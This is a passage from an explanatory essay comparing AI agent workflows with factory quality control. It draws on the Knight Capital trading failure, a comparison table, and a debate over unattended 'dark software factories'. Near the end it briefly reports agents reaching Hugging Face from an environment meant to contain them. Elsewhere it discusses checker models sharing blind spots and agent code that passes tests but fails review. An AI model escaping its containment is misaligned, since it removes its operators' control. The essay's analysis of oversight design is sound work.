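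Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, its system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error involving the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

People were at work at Knight that morning, and senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate the account would have passed its limit in about a second. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

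Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function on those servers too. Stopping everything would have been much safer than a quick repair based on a wrong diagnosis.

Knight's router was ordinary software that followed fixed rules, like a factory machine, and engineers could have reproduced the failure by sending the same kind of order to the same server. But like an AI agent's workflow, it acted on the outside world faster than anyone could check, and nobody could simply take the trades back. The failure at Knight shows that having people present is not enough if they have no alarm they trust and no authority or instructions to stop the system.

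The legal outcome is also useful for AI workflows because the SEC found that Knight had broken a rule by lacking proper controls, whatever had caused the faulty orders. The rule required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders just before they reached the market and block orders that exceeded a preset financial limit. It also required the chief executive to certify the controls each year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

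A similar rule for companies that let agents spend money would avoid much of the difficulty of finding the decisive error. A regulator could penalise the wholesaler for having no spending limit without knowing which step had misread the list. However, the penalty wouldn't compensate anyone, and the rule would be excessive for a small business that mainly risks its own money.

### Testing the comparison

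The first four points in the table favour the comparison, and the other six are the main objections to it.

| Point | Factory | AI workflow | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Sizes and tolerances | Rules for an acceptable result | For narrow tasks |
| Stopping on a defect | Sensor stops the machine | Rule blocks the action | If software can detect the defect |
| Tracing a batch | Batch number on the goods | Record of versions and data used | For finding errors, less for undoing them |
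| Producer's liability | Seller of the goods | Vendor or deployer | Mostly for physical harm |
| Inputs | Materials of known size and type | Documents and messages from anyone | Rarely |
| Repeating faults | Often repeat until repaired | May occur one time in ten | Partly |
| Inspection | Independent gauges | Often another language model | Only with independent evidence |
| Shared suppliers | Common parts in many products | One model in thousands of firms | Partly |
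| Updates | Planned and tested | Sometimes made without notice | Not by default |
| Where the harm occurs | Defects can wait in the plant | Actions take effect outside | Not by default |

A factory drawing might require a shaft to be 20 millimetres wide, give or take 0.02. The wholesaler could write a similar specification for its orders, requiring the number of items to match the forecast, rounded up to a full box. The order for 7,200 items would fail that check. It would be much harder to specify a good reply to an angry customer so exactly.

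Stopping on a defect also applies to AI workflows, but retrying automatically may not. At Tsukuba, when a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again without stopping, which does no harm. An ordering agent that gets no confirmation and tries again may buy the goods twice, so it should first check whether the supplier received the original order.

The strongest objection is that a factory has more control over its inputs. It can specify the steel it buys and reject a delivery that doesn't match. Even the robots at Tsukuba that pick parts from a disordered pile work with a known set of parts. A language model is useful largely because it can handle documents that nobody has seen before, and the supplier can rewrite its list at any time. The wholesaler could reduce this difference by holding any list whose format had changed until someone had looked at it. That would have prevented the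 whole loss but caused an occasional delay.

Faults that don't repeat are less of a problem than they seem, because factories have intermittent faults too, and control charts were made for processes that vary by chance. The larger problem is that a model may misread one supplier's list 0.1% of the time and the next supplier's 10% of the time, so a normal error rate of 2% may not predict the rate on tomorrow's documents well.

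Factory inspections can also share the flaws of the production process. If a machine and the gauge that checks its parts are calibrated to the same faulty reference, bad parts will pass inspection. Manufacturers deal with this by regularly comparing their gauges with an outside standard. A checker model that shares blind spots with the model it checks also needs regular comparison with an outside standard.

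Manufacturers also share suppliers. Takata's faulty airbag inflators were in tens of millions of cars from many carmakers. But those defects spread over several years as the cars were sold, and each car had an identification number that helped its maker trace it. A hosted model can change for thousands of businesses on the same day, and some may not know that their vendor uses the model.

Car manufacturers commonly require their suppliers to announce a change in materials or process and get approval before shipping the new parts. Deployers could ask vendors for similar notice before a model changes, and for time to test the new version on old price lists. A large customer might get this, but a small wholesaler would more realistically ask to stay on one model version for as long as the developer offers it, and run its own tests before switching.

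Knight's failure shows that advance notice is not enough. The firm planned its update and installed it in stages, but did not have a second person check the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the failure.

The last objection, that a workflow acts outside the plant, is most serious when the action cannot be undone. A factory can hold finished goods in a warehouse until inspectors have tested them. The wholesaler could likewise hold orders until 8 a.m. and have someone spend a few minutes reading the totals. The workflow would no longer be fully automated, but most of the saving in labour would remain. Holding actions for review is harder when an agent needs to act outside the company throughout its task. Containment can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an environment meant to contain them.

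### The dispute over dark software factories

Osmani traces the term "software factory" to a 1968 paper by the computer scientist Bob Bemer, and cites FANUC and Xiaomi as plants that ship products no human has checked. But the Xiaomi plant has 220 employees, which makes it closer to what Osmani calls a "light" factory, where people still check the output before it ships.

Mechanical Orchard, a company that replaces old business software, makes the best case for the comparison. It argues that programmers can leave the process if they define precisely what they want and have an independent way to prove they got it. Its engineers get that proof by running the old and new systems on the same inputs and treating every difference in output as unfinished work. The agent that writes the code never evaluates it, and people take part only at the start and the end.

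Mechanical Orchard sells this service, so it has an interest in the argument, but its reasoning is good for the work it describes. A system that has run for decades is much better evidence of what a customer needs than another model's opinion. However, the method can copy the old system's mistakes, and it has nothing to check the results against when the business needs something new. The company accepts that some problems need a person's judgement partway through, and says such work doesn't belong in a dark factory.

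In *The Production Line Nobody Designed*, Tandem argues against using dark factories for most important software. Tandem is a consultancy that sells the services of senior engineers, so it also has something to gain from its argument. It agrees that automation suits repetitive, well-specified jobs, such as updating the same component in 40 programs. But it argues that in almost every successful case, an experienced person chose the job, wrote the specification and designed the checks. It also argues that people building new and complicated products work out what "correct" means as they build, so removing them also removes their judgement.

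Tandem's best evidence comes from METR, which gave the maintainers of three open-source projects 296 code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed automated tests. The maintainers rejected about half, so passing the tests was a poor substitute for the standard they actually used. Some of the rejections may have been about style or how easy the code would be to maintain, rather than whether it worked.

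Osmani reports a rule of thumb from Dex Horthy, HumanLayer's co-founder, that an agent works reliably for three to ten steps and starts to lose track after twenty. Newer models have probably raised those numbers, since they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Horthy's example of a job that is safe to leave unattended is still sensible. Each night, an agent fixes one kind of minor fault in the code and submits a single change short enough for someone to read in the morning.

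The two sides disagree more about how much work meets the conditions for removing people than about the conditions themselves. The wholesaler's order seems to meet them easily, since it is simple to specify and much the same every night, so both sides might have automated it. Mechanical Orchard's method would compare the workflow with the buyer's past orders, but those all used the old price list. The workflow could match every one and still misread the new list the first night it was used.
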